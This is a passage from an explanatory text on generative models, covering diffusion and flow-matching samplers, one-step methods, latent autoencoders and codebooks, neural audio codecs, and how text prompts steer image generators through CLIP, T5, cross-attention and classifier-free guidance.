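Predicting the noise amounts to guessing the clean image, because subtracting the predicted noise from x_t and rescaling gives that guess. Xiao and colleagues use this equivalence to describe each DDPM step as guessing the clean image and then sampling a slightly less noisy one. The whole sampling loop is:

1. Draw x from pure noise.
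2. For t = 1000, 999, …, 1:
   - run the network on x and t to get ε̂;
   - compute the clean guess x̂₀ = (x − √(1 − a) × ε̂) / √a;
   - set x ← √a′ × x̂₀ + √(1 − a′ − σ²) × ε̂ + σ × z.
3. Output x.

Here a′ is the value of a at the next, less noisy step, z is fresh noise, and σ sets how much of it the program adds. In effect, each pass through the loop guesses the whole clean image and then puts most of the noise back.

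The two-value example shows why it does this. Set σ to 0, use only three noise levels and start from 0.5:

| a | Current value | Clean guess | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

Stopping after the first guess would give 0.05, the equivalent of a blurred picture. After three runs of the denoiser, the output is almost exactly +1. A start at −0.5 would end at −1 in the same way. With enough steps, positive starts end at +1 and negative ones at −1, so both values appear equally often, as they do in the data. With photographs, Ho and colleagues found that large-scale features appeared first and details last.

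On CIFAR-10, DDPM reached an FID of 3.17. Song and Ermon's model had scored 25.32 a year earlier, and the best GAN in the comparison that also generated images without being given a category scored 3.26. Much of DDPM's result came from changing the loss. The likelihood bound, which resembles the one for variational autoencoders, gives extra weight to steps with hardly any noise. Ho and colleagues weighted all steps equally, so training focused more on the harder, noisier ones. This slightly worsened the bound on the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, from 3.70 to 3.75, but improved the FID from 13.51 to 3.17.

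Both bit counts were poor for the time, since an autoregressive transformer needed only 2.80. More than half of DDPM's bits encoded differences too small to see. DDPM is thus another case in which likelihood did not match visible quality.

### Why regression is stable, and what it costs

A GAN's generator has to improve against a discriminator that is also changing, whereas a diffusion network has a fixed target, the noise that the program added. Every update to the diffusion network is meant to lower the same loss. In Goodfellow's game V = xy, the two players spiralled away from the equilibrium. If both players instead try to lower ½(x² + y²), steps of the same size multiply their distance from the minimum by 0.9 each round, and after 100 rounds less than 0.003% of that distance remains. A real network's loss is far less regular, but no second network shifts its minimum during training.

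The regression loss also penalises mode collapse. Every training image enters the average, so a network can't lower its loss by ignoring one kind of picture. For the two-value data under the heaviest noise, a denoiser that always guesses +1 is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2. Guessing 0 gives an error of only 1. *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) credits diffusion models with surpassing GANs in quality and diversity while avoiding GANs' instability and mode collapse.

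Some designs are unstable even when trained by regression. Ho and colleagues found that training became unstable when the network also learned the width of each reverse step. Liu and colleagues complain that diffusion models need an extensive search for good settings.

The main drawback is that generation requires running the network many times. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Jiaming Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) compared DDPM with a GAN on the same graphics processor. Generating 50,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels took about 20 hours with DDPM and less than a minute with the GAN. At 256 × 256 pixels, DDPM would have needed nearly 1,000 hours for the same number of images, or more than a minute per image. Guidance, which strengthens the effect of a prompt, adds to the computation because it needs a second prediction at each step.

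But 1,000 runs is far fewer than pixel-by-pixel generation takes, and the number of diffusion steps doesn't have to increase with image size. Each step also updates every pixel, so a later step can correct an earlier mistake.

### Fewer steps with the same network

Song and colleagues noticed that DDPM's loss depends only on how each noisy image relates to the clean one, not on how one noisy image leads to the next. The same trained network therefore works with many samplers, including ones that skip some noise levels. Their sampler, DDIM, sets σ to 0 in the loop above, so all the randomness comes from the starting noise. It produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than DDPM, with what they describe as a minor loss of quality.

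Without fresh noise at each step, a given starting point always leads to the same image. Using more or fewer steps from the same starting point also gave images with similar large-scale features, so a user could preview an image in a few steps and then refine it with more. Blending two starting points produced a gradual transition between their images.

DDIM's update closely resembles Euler's method for solving a differential equation. Euler's method computes the current velocity, moves in a straight line for a short time, and then repeats. Its error depends on how much the true path bends during each step. If the path were straight and the speed constant, one step would be enough.

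### Flow matching

Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity directly, along a path that the designer chooses. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, and Liu and colleagues, who call their version rectified flow, arrived at closely related methods at about the same time. Both favour the simplest path, a straight line from a random piece of noise to a random training image:

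x_t = (1 − t) × noise + t × image

Time runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), the reverse of diffusion. Along the straight line from noise to image, the velocity is always image − noise. The training program picks an image, some noise and a time t, then adjusts the network to lower the squared error ‖(image − noise) − v(x_t, t)‖², where x_t is the point on the line at time t and v is the network's predicted velocity. To generate an image, a program draws noise and follows v from t = 0 to t = 1.

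Many such lines, leading to different images, pass near any given point, and the network minimizes squared error by predicting their average velocity. This average carries the same amount of probability through every place at every moment as the separate lines do, so noise that follows it exactly ends up with the data distribution. Nobody can compute the average directly, since it involves every possible image, but Lipman and colleagues proved that training on one line at a time gives the same gradient, on average, as training on the average velocity.

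The average velocity is another form of the denoiser's best guess:

v(x, t) = (best guess of the image − x) / (1 − t)

With bell-curve noise, a network can predict the noise, the clean image, the score or the velocity, and the other three can be calculated from its prediction with simple arithmetic. Diffusion and flow matching differ mainly in their noise schedules and in how heavily training weights errors at each noise level. Lipman and colleagues treat the standard diffusion schedules as special cases of their method. The straight-line version starts from exactly pure noise at t = 0, whereas a diffusion schedule only approaches pure noise. At the other end, *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, a 2026 theoretical paper, stops the flow just before t = 1 because the velocity may grow without limit there.

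The sampler's path can curve even when the training lines are straight. In the two-value example, a sample that starts at 0.5 is equally likely to be heading for −1 or +1, so its average velocity is −0.5. With Euler's method, a single step of length 1 lands on 0, two steps end at 0.46 and four end at 0.9999. The first three of those four steps take the sample to 0.38, 0.31 and 0.42, so it drifts towards 0, the average of the two values, before turning back. The sampler's paths can't cross as the training lines do, because the network gives only one velocity for each place and time.

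Lipman and colleagues tested how much the straight lines helped by training the same network in several ways. On ImageNet photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, the results were:

| Training method | FID | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 17.36 | 264 |
| Flow matching, diffusion schedule | 16.88 | 187 |
| Flow matching, straight lines | 14.45 | 138 |

Straight paths gave better images than DDPM with about half as many runs. Flow matching with the diffusion schedule helped less, and on CIFAR-10 its FID was worse than DDPM's (8.06 against 7.48). Most of the improvement in quality therefore seems to come from the path. Ho and colleagues' own DDPM had reached 3.17 on CIFAR-10, so the test is better evidence of how the methods compare than of how well each can perform. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) lists large-scale uses in images, video, speech and other audio, as well as in proteins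 and robotics.

### One-step generation

Liu and colleagues straighten the sampler's paths with a procedure called reflow. They train a flow on random pairs of noise and images, run it from many pieces of noise, and train a second flow on each piece paired with the image it produced. In the two-value example, the first flow sends every positive start to +1 and every negative start to −1. The new lines to +1 never cross those to −1, so the second flow doesn't have to average their velocities. From a start of 0.5, the velocity is now +0.5, and one step lands exactly on +1.

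With photographs, a single reflow makes the paths nearly straight. Liu and colleagues proved that repeating the procedure reduces the bend in the paths towards zero if each flow is learned exactly. In practice, they advise against many repetitions, because each new flow is trained on the output of the last and errors can accumulate.

Distillation trains a network to skip the path. A slow model, the teacher, turns many pieces of noise into images, and the new network, the student, learns to produce the same image from the same noise in one run. This is regression again, but the averaging does much less harm because each piece of noise has one correct answer instead of many possible images. The teacher still has to generate the student's examples, which takes a lot of computing.

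Consistency models, introduced in 2023, use the fact that all points on one path lead to the same image. The network takes an image at any noise level and outputs the end of its path. Training makes the network's outputs for two neighbouring points on a path agree, while a fixed rule requires it to return a clean image unchanged. Agreement then spreads from the clean end of the path to pure noise. In the two-value example, at a = 0.01 and x = 0.5, a denoiser outputs 0.05, the average of the possible clean values, whereas a perfect consistency model outputs +1, where the path ends. A teacher can supply the neighbouring points, but the method also works without one.

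MeanFlow, a method from 2025, keeps velocity but averages it over time. From 0.5, the velocity at the start of the curved path is −0.5, but the sample ends at +1 after one unit of time, so its mean velocity over the whole path is +0.5. A network that predicts this mean can generate in one step. To train it without simulating whole paths, MeanFlow uses an identity between the mean velocity u from time t to a later time s and the velocity v at time t:

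u = v + (s − t) × (rate at which u changes along the path)

The training program takes v from a straight line between noise and an image, as in flow matching, and computes the rate of change from the network itself. Training needs no teacher, but the target is less fixed than in ordinary flow matching because it depends partly on the network's own predictions.

One-step methods usually give up some quality, and the two-value example shows one reason. The output of a perfect one-step generator has to jump from −1 to +1 as its input crosses 0, but a neural network's output usually changes smoothly. If the change takes place between −0.05 and +0.05, the roughly 4% of starting points in that range produce values that are not in the data. With photographs, the equivalent would be a blurred or malformed mixture of two kinds of picture. A sampler with many steps can build up the jump gradually,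 but one with too few steps has the same weakness. For example, the three-step run described earlier would end at 0.46 instead of +1 if it started from 0.05.

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report a one-step FID of 4.85, against 3.17 for DDPM with 1,000 steps. The networks and training differ, so the comparison is rough, but the loss in quality is small for a thousandfold cut in the number of runs. Their recall was 0.51, so the model covered only about half of the real images. Consistency models and MeanFlow can also run in two or more steps, which takes longer but usually recovers some of the lost quality.

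## Compressing images, video and sound before modelling them

Besides running a diffusion network fewer times, engineers can reduce the computation in each run by giving the network less data. Most current systems therefore generate a compressed representation, called a latent, which a decoder expands into the full image, video or sound.

This works because much of the raw data is detail that people barely notice. DDPM's loss already gave such detail little weight, but *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) points out that the network still had to process every pixel in training and at every sampling step. Training the best pixel models of the time took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on one graphics processor, and generating 50,000 images took about five days on a newer one.

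### Latent diffusion

Rombach and colleagues train two systems, one after the other. The first is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a small grid of numbers and rebuilds it. Its training combines three losses:

- The reconstruction loss compares the rebuilt image with the original, pixel by pixel. Used alone, it produces the blur familiar from early variational autoencoders.
- The perceptual loss runs both images through a pretrained recognition network and compares their features. Grass with its blades in slightly different places has a large pixel error but similar features.
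- The adversarial loss comes from a discriminator that judges small patches of the image.

A weak version of the variational autoencoder's penalty also keeps the latents from spreading too widely. With so weak a penalty, a random draw from the standard bell curve presumably won't decode into a good picture, so a second model has to learn which latents are probable.

That second model is an ordinary diffusion model, trained on latents instead of pixels while the autoencoder stays frozen. To generate an image, the diffusion model samples a latent and the decoder converts it to pixels in one pass.

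Freezing the autoencoder avoids a conflict between the two tasks. If the encoder were also trained to lower the diffusion loss, it could give every image the same latent. The noise would then be trivial to predict, but the decoder would have no information about the image. Systems that train both parts together have to balance the two losses. A frozen autoencoder can also serve many generators. *MOVA* (2026) describes an open model for video with sound that reuses the video and audio autoencoders from two earlier systems without changing either.

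Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, grew out of this work. Its autoencoder, as *SlotDiT* (2026) describes it, shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8 and stores 4 numbers in each cell of the resulting grid. A 512 × 512 colour image has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers, and its latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. Storage shrinks by less because a latent number usually takes 16 or 32 bits and a colour value takes 8. The computation needed to run the generator depends mainly on the size of the grid, which has 64 times fewer positions than the image has pixels.

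### How far to compress

Rombach and colleagues trained autoencoders with many combinations of cell size and numbers per cell. The table gives results for six of them on ImageNet photographs. The typical error is calculated from the paper's signal-to-noise ratios, and the FID compares rebuilt photographs with the originals.

| Cell size in pixels | Numbers per cell | Reduction | Typical error per colour value, out of 255 | FID |
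|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 2 | 6-fold | 6 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 16-fold | 11 | 0.27 |
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 48-fold | 16 | 0.90 |
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 48-fold | 16 | 0.87 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 48-fold | 20 | 2.04 |
| 32 × 32 | 16 | 192-fold | 24 | 7.3 |

Three of these autoencoders reduce the data 48-fold. Cells of 8 and 16 pixels do about equally well, provided the larger cells hold more numbers, but cells of 32 pixels do worse. An error of 16 levels would be obvious in a clear sky, but most of the error presumably falls on edges and textures, where it is harder to notice.

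Rombach and colleagues then trained diffusion models of the same size for the same number of steps, on pixels and on latents with cells of 2 to 32 pixels. The models for pixels and for 2-pixel cells improved slowly, while the one for 32-pixel cells soon stopped improving because its autoencoder had discarded too much. Cells of 4 and 8 pixels gave the best balance. After two million steps, the model with 8-pixel cells had an FID 38 points lower than the pixel model's.

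This large gap arose mostly because pixel models take much longer to train. Given enough computing, they did nearly as well. ADM, a leading pixel model with 554 million weights, had an FID of 10.94 on ImageNet without guidance, against 10.56 for a latent model with 400 million. On photographs of bedrooms ADM was better, at 1.90 against 2.95, though Rombach and colleagues used about a quarter of its training resources. The main benefit of latents was therefore that they needed less computing, which let many more researchers work on high-resolution generation.

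### Learned codebooks

An autoregressive model usually chooses each token from a finite list, but a latent made of continuous numbers has no such list. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, a model that uses vector quantisation to provide one. This list, called a codebook, is a numbered set of vectors learned in training. For each cell of the latent, the program finds the codebook vector closest to the encoder's output and stores only its number. The decoder receives the vector itself.

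Suppose the codebook has four entries: (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). If the encoder outputs (3.1, 0.8), the closest entry is (4, 0), at a squared distance of 0.81 + 0.64 = 1.45. The program stores that entry's position in the codebook, 2, which takes two bits.

Choosing the closest entry blocks ordinary training of the encoder, because a tiny change in its output usually leaves the choice the same, making the gradient zero. Van den Oord and colleagues copy the gradient at the decoder's input back to the encoder's output, as if the lookup had not happened. A second loss moves each chosen entry towards the encoder outputs matched to it, and a third keeps those outputs close to their entries.

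The VQ-VAE used a codebook of 512 entries to reduce a 128 × 128 photograph to a 32 × 32 grid of codes. Each code takes 9 bits, so the whole image takes 9,216 bits instead of 393,216, about 43 times fewer. The rebuilt images looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. A PixelCNN trained on the codes then needed 1,024 predictions per image instead of 49,152.

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) introduced VQGAN in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. It added perceptual and adversarial losses, which allowed stronger compression and which latent diffusion later adopted. VQGAN reduced an image of 256 × 256 pixels to 16 × 16 codes from a codebook of 1,024, or 2,560 bits in all, and a transformer predicted the codes one after another. These 256 codes were the longest sequence on which they could train their transformer with a 12-gigabyte graphics processor. Compressing larger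 images enough to fit this limit visibly damaged them, so the transformer instead predicted their codes using a window that slid across the grid.

Codebooks lose more detail than continuous latents on a grid of the same size. In a comparison by Rombach and colleagues, VQGAN's rebuilt photographs had an FID of 4.98 even with 16,384 entries, whereas the continuous autoencoder with 16 numbers per cell scored 0.87. Choosing one of 16,384 entries records only 14 bits per cell. Codebooks can also collapse. *Robust Residual Finite Scalar Quantization for Neural Compression* (2025) explains that if the encoder's outputs always land near the same few entries, the others get little or no training signal and stay unused.

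### Neural audio codecs

A codec is a program that compresses sound and restores it. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) describes a codec made of an encoder, codebooks and a decoder, all trained together. The encoder turns every 320 samples into one vector, called a frame, so a second of sound at 24,000 samples becomes 75 frames. At 6,000 bits a second, each frame gets 80 bits. A single codebook that used all 80 bits would need 2^80 entries, about 10^24, which no computer could store.

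SoundStream uses residual quantisation instead. The first codebook gives a rough match, and each later codebook encodes the error that remains. In the example above, the first match left an error of (3.1, 0.8) − (4, 0) = (−0.9, 0.8). If a second codebook contains (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), its closest entry is (−1, 1). The two entries add up to (3, 1), and the squared error falls from 1.45 to 0.05. Together, the two codebooks store eight entries and cover 16 combinations. SoundStream's eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each cover all 2^80 combinations with 8,192 stored vectors.

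Each code takes 10 bits, so the codec uses

75 frames × 8 codes × 10 bits = 6,000 bits a second

Uncompressed 16-bit sound at the same rate takes 24,000 × 16 = 384,000 bits per second, 64 times as many. With the codec, an autoregressive model predicts 600 codes for each second of sound instead of 24,000 samples. In training, Zeghidour and colleagues used only the first few codebooks for some examples, chosen at random. This makes the early codes useful without the later ones, so one codec can run at several bit rates.

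EnCodec, from Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022), in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*, has a similar design. Listeners rated five-second clips on a scale from 1 to 100 without knowing which clip was the original. Opus, a widely used conventional codec, ran at the same 6,000 bits a second:

| Recording | Original | EnCodec | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 95.5 | 83.1 | 30.1 |
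| Noisy speech | 93.9 | 69.4 | 19.1 |
| Music, first set | 93.2 | 92.9 | 20.6 |
| Music, second set | 97.1 | 91.3 | 17.9 |

EnCodec came close to the original on music but clearly damaged speech with background noise. The comparison with Opus also favours EnCodec, because 6,000 bits a second is the lowest rate Opus supports. EVS, a conventional codec for phone calls, scored 84.4 on clean speech and 80.0 on noisy speech at 9,600 bits a second. The original recordings were sampled at 24 kHz and so contain no frequencies above 12 kHz, which means the scores do not apply to full-range music.

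Défossez and colleagues also compared versions of EnCodec trained with different discriminators. The version that reproduced the waveform most accurately got the lowest listening score, 60.7. The one trained with their own discriminator was less accurate but scored 77.5.

A small transformer trained to predict EnCodec's codes cut the average rate from 6,000 to 4,100 bits a second without changing the sound. The codes therefore still contain patterns, which a generative model of speech or music has to learn. Residual quantisation has since become the dominant method in neural audio compression, and more recent designs vary how much of it they use. *SwitchCodec* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines one shared codebook with others that it activates to suit the input, because a simple sound needs fewer codes than a complex one.

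### Compressing video in time

Sharma and colleagues describe video autoencoders that compress each frame separately and others that compress space and time together. Compressing frames separately lets engineers reuse an image autoencoder, but it stores unchanged parts of a scene, such as a wall, again in every frame. It can also rebuild them slightly differently each time, which appears as flicker. A joint autoencoder uses convolutions that span several frames as well as neighbouring pixels, so one latent frame can represent several real ones.

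*MOVA*'s training clips have 193 frames, one initial frame plus eight seconds at 24 frames a second. An autoencoder might encode the first frame alone and the rest in groups of four, shrink each side of the frame by a factor of 8 and store 16 numbers per cell. At 1280 × 720 pixels, this would reduce the clip from 534 million numbers to 49 × 160 × 90 × 16, or 11.3 million. That 47-fold reduction is almost the same as Stable Diffusion's, because compression in time offsets storing four times as many numbers in each cell.

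### From latents to tokens

A codebook index can serve directly as a token, but a transformer that works on continuous latents first has to cut them into patches. If each patch covers 2 × 2 cells, Stable Diffusion's 64 × 64 × 4 latent becomes 1,024 patches of 16 numbers. The network turns each patch into a token by multiplying it by a learned matrix, which gives a longer list, often of a thousand numbers or more, and adding information about the patch's position. After the last layer, another matrix turns each token into 16 numbers, the predicted noise or velocity for that patch.

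The autoencoder and the patches both reduce the number of attention scores. With one token per pixel, a 512 × 512 image would need 69 billion scores in each attention operation. With one token per latent cell it needs 17 million, and with one per patch about a million. Using the same patches, the eight-second clip has 49 × 80 × 45 = 176,400 tokens, 172 times as many as the image.

Video tokens have positions in time, height and width, while sound tokens have positions only in time. *MOVA*'s audio latents are much denser in time than its video latents, so it rescales the video positions to line up tokens from the same moment.

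### What compression loses

The generator trains only on latents, so it cannot learn details that the encoder discards. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders can limit performance on tasks that need pixel-level accuracy, even though very little quality is lost with 4-pixel cells.

Compression should damage small text and distant faces most. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reduces each 8-by-8-pixel cell from 192 numbers to four. A letter eight pixels high may fall into a single cell. A face 24 pixels wide covers about nine cells, which leaves 36 numbers for the eyes, nose, mouth and expression, while a face that fills the picture gets thousands. The adversarial loss rewards detail that looks real, whether or not it is correct, so the decoder may replace lost lettering with strokes that resemble letters but spell nothing. Garbled small text can therefore come from the autoencoder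 as well as the generator. Encoding and decoding a real photograph of a street sign, without using the generator, shows how much of the damage comes from the autoencoder.

Fast motion causes a similar problem in time. A ball that crosses a 1280-pixel frame in one second moves 53 pixels between frames. If one latent frame stands for four real ones, it has to hold four positions spread over 160 pixels in the same space that a still scene uses for one, which is likely to cause smearing or ghosting.

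Compressing sound loses different details. When van den Oord and colleagues compressed speech into a sequence 64 times shorter than the waveform, the rebuilt recordings had the same words but different intonation.

### Pretrained features and pixels

Some recent work keeps the two-stage design but replaces the encoder. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) argues that most systems still use an outdated encoder, whose latents hold too little information and are poorly organised because it was trained only to reconstruct images. The paper instead uses frozen vision networks such as DINO and SigLIP, and trains only a decoder to turn their features back into pixels. These features already group similar objects together, which should make them easier to model. The paper reports faster training and better samples than the usual autoencoder gives.

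This changes the purpose of the latent. The paper describes its reconstruction as working "without compression", and each position has so many features that the diffusion transformer has to be modified to handle them. The saving comes from having fewer positions and better-organised numbers. A less drastic option is to train an ordinary autoencoder but also make its latents resemble a vision network's features. *SlotDiT* tests its own method against both kinds. The autoencoder of the second kind stores 32 numbers for each 16-by-16-pixel cell, so it reduces the data only 24-fold, half as much as Stable Diffusion's.

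The other way to avoid an autoencoder's losses is to model pixels directly, which large patches make practical. Cutting a 512 × 512 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 1,024 tokens, as many as Stable Diffusion's latent gives with 2 × 2 patches. Attention then takes the same amount of computation, and no encoder discards small text. But each token now represents 768 numbers instead of 16, and the network has to learn all the barely visible detail that an autoencoder would have removed.

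## How a model follows a text prompt

A text-to-image model trains on captioned images. Training works as it usually does for diffusion, except that the network receives the caption along with the noisy image. A caption such as "a red bus in the snow" rules out most of the clean images that could be under the noise, so a network that uses the words makes smaller errors. Saharia, Chan and colleagues trained Google's Imagen on about 860 million captioned images (*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, 2022).

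### Turning words into vectors

The network cannot use raw text, so a text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors, usually one for each token. Many early systems took their encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million of these pairs from the internet for *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One network turns a picture into a vector, and the other turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

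CLIP's training is called contrastive. A batch of N pairs allows N × N pairings of a picture with a caption, of which only N are real, and the loss falls as the real pairings become more similar than the others. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with one other. The program multiplies both numbers by a learned factor, which starts at about 14, and converts the results into probabilities. The right caption gets a probability of 81% at the starting factor and 99.995% at the maximum factor of 100. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model had to distinguish each picture's caption from 32,767 wrong ones.

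Radford and colleagues had first trained a network to predict each image's caption word for word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories a third as fast as a second network, which predicted the caption's words in any order. A network trained to match images with captions learned four times faster than the second.

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, relied heavily on CLIP. According to *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024), one model predicted a CLIP image vector from the prompt, and a decoder turned that vector into a picture.

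Imagen instead used T5-XXL as its text encoder, a language model with 4.6 billion weights trained only on text. Saharia and colleagues did not train it further. They found that enlarging the text encoder improved image quality and fit to the prompt much more than enlarging the image model did. T5-XXL and CLIP gave similar results with ordinary captions, but on DrawBench, a set of 200 difficult prompts, human raters preferred the T5-XXL version in all 11 categories.

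Text-only models learn from far more writing than captions provide, and filling in missing words requires some grasp of which words belong together. But T5-XXL was also much larger than CLIP's text encoder, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of text-only training from that of size.

### Connecting the words to the picture

In cross-attention, each patch of the picture supplies a query, and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value. For the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball", a patch where a ball is forming might take half of its update from "ball", a third from "blue" and the rest from the other words. Patches elsewhere take different mixtures. Saharia and colleagues found that cross-attention worked significantly better than averaging the prompt into a single vector.

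Joint attention puts the text tokens and image tokens into one sequence, where every token can draw on every other, so the vectors for the words also change as the picture takes shape. With 1,024 image tokens and 50 text tokens, joint attention computes about 1.15 million attention scores, compared with 1.10 million for attention within the image plus cross-attention, so the extra computation is small.

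### Guidance

Even with these connections, images often fit their prompts only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a way to strengthen the prompt's effect. During training, the program sometimes blanks out the condition (10% of the time for Imagen), so the same network learns to predict with and without a prompt. During sampling, the program makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

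prediction = unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted)

Suppose colour values run from −1 to +1, and the network's guess for one value in the clean image is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. If w = 3, the result is 0.2 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 1.1, which is above the range. Setting w to 1 gives the ordinary prompted guess, 0.5. The formula works equally well on predicted noise.

Guidance reduces variety because it favours pictures that fit the prompt unmistakably. In theory, it multiplies the probability of each image by roughly p(prompt | image) to the power w. For example, clear portraits of a dog and pictures of a distant dog in a field might be equally common overall, while the prompt "dog" has a probability of 0.9 given a portrait and 0.6 given a distant dog. Without guidance (w = 1), 60% of the results are portraits. With w = 3, the ratio of portraits to distant dogs becomes 0.9³ to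 0.6³, and 77% are portraits.

Ho and Salimans measured this trade-off on ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, using category labels instead of text. The Inception Score in the table rises when a recognition network can classify the images confidently. Their values of w are one lower than those used here.

| w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
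| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both measures. Stronger guidance makes individual images easier to recognise, but the set as a whole matches real photographs less well. As with GANs, you can't see the loss of variety by looking at a single picture. *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the method.

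If w is too high, colours become garish and the image looks unnatural. No training image contains a value above 1, but Saharia and colleagues found that strong guidance pushes many guesses out of range, like the 1.1 in the example. The network then has to continue from an image unlike any it trained on. Cutting every value off at 1 helps, but it turns both 1.05 and 1.1 into 1, losing the detail between them. Imagen instead picks a limit s near the top of the image's values, cuts off anything beyond it and divides everything by s. With s = 1.1, the two values become about 0.95 and 1, so they stay different.

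### Why early models mixed things up

Early models could produce a red cube and a blue ball separately, but often swapped the colours when a prompt asked for both. They also miscounted objects and put them in the wrong places. Contrastive training, in which a model learns to match images with their captions, partly explains these errors. The caption for a picture of a horse eating grass usually appears among captions about kitchens and cars, so the model can pick it out from the words "horse" and "grass" without using their order.

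In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues gave CLIP a picture and two captions that differed only in which adjective went with which noun. CLIP chose the correct caption 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For spatial relations such as "behind", it scored 56%. They also shuffled the words of captions in a standard image search test, and most models did almost as well with the shuffled captions. They suggested that this weakness explained the errors of image generators that used CLIP, but they did not test any generators.

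The encoder is unlikely to be the only cause, though. A later paper, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025), trained simple classifiers on CLIP's vectors for scenes of coloured shapes. A classifier could name the colour of a given object almost 100% of the time from the caption's vector alone, and 96% of the time from the picture's vector, but CLIP itself matched pictures to the right captions only 56% of the time. Both vectors contained the information about which colour belonged to which object, but CLIP lost it when comparing them. An image generator that takes in CLIP's text vectors could in principle learn to use that information.

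Incomplete captions are another cause. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the 2023 paper on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues point out that people who write captions usually leave out the number, position, colour and size of objects. In one example, the caption for a photograph of a bathtub was just the name of a plumbing shop's website. If few captions mention that a picture shows seven apples, a network gets little practice in connecting the word "seven" with seven objects. Counting is presumably harder still because patches far apart in the image have to add up to the right total, and one extra apple barely changes the average error per pixel.

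### Better captions

Betker and colleagues trained a separate model to describe images and used it to write new captions for their training set. The longer captions described the background, the colours and any visible lettering as well as the main subject. They then trained identical image models on different captions. Models trained on synthetic captions did slightly better than those trained on the original captions when prompted with original captions, and much better when prompted with detailed ones. A mixture of 95% synthetic and 5% original captions worked better than mixtures with a smaller share of synthetic captions.

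They measured this with CLIP similarity, which is a poor test of whether the right object has the right colour. DrawBench provides more direct evidence: GPT-V, a model that takes images as input, judged 70% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct, against 49% for DALL-E 2. But Betker and colleagues caution that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, and GPT-V did no better than chance at judging counts. Two other papers support the basic finding. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) improved an existing image model by training it further on synthetic captions, and *i1* (2026), an open recipe for text-to-image models, got better results with five generated captions per image.

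A model trained this way inherits its captioner's weaknesses. DALL-E 3 remained unreliable with phrases like "to the left of" because its captioner was too. It also misspelled words in pictures, which Betker and colleagues tentatively blamed on its text encoder, T5. T5's tokens often stand for whole words, so the image model has to learn their spelling indirectly.

Training on long captions creates a new problem because most people type short prompts. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 expand each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it, which raised the score on DrawBench from 70% to 81%.

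### Tuning on human preferences

Developers can also adjust a trained model using people's choices between two images made from the same prompt. In one common method, a second network, the reward model, learns to give each image a score r that makes the recorded choices probable:

P(first image preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

The difference between two images' reward model scores gives the probability that people would choose one over the other, as in the Elo formula but on a different scale. Scores of 2 and 1 mean that people would choose the first image 73% of the time. The training program then changes the generator's weights so that its images score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the images people chose and rejected.

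Noise-prediction training averages the error over every pixel, whereas voters comparing images judge the whole picture. An image can win just because it has the right number of apples. But voters may also choose the prettier picture over the more accurate one, and the generator can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

### Language models that plan or produce the image

Since 2025, leading companies have given language models a larger role in making images. OpenAI's GPT-4o image generation and Google's Gemini image models, known as Nano Banana, work inside chatbots, so a user can upload a photograph or ask for changes over several messages.

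The simplest published design treats an image as a continuation of the text. The developers add the entries of an image codebook to the language model's vocabulary. After the prompt, the model predicts the image codes one by one, as VQGAN's transformer does, and a decoder turns them into pixels. The first DALL-E, a 2021 model with 12 billion weights, worked this way. Because the prompt and image form a single sequence, the model can use every word and every earlier code to predict the next code, and it doesn't need a separate text encoder.

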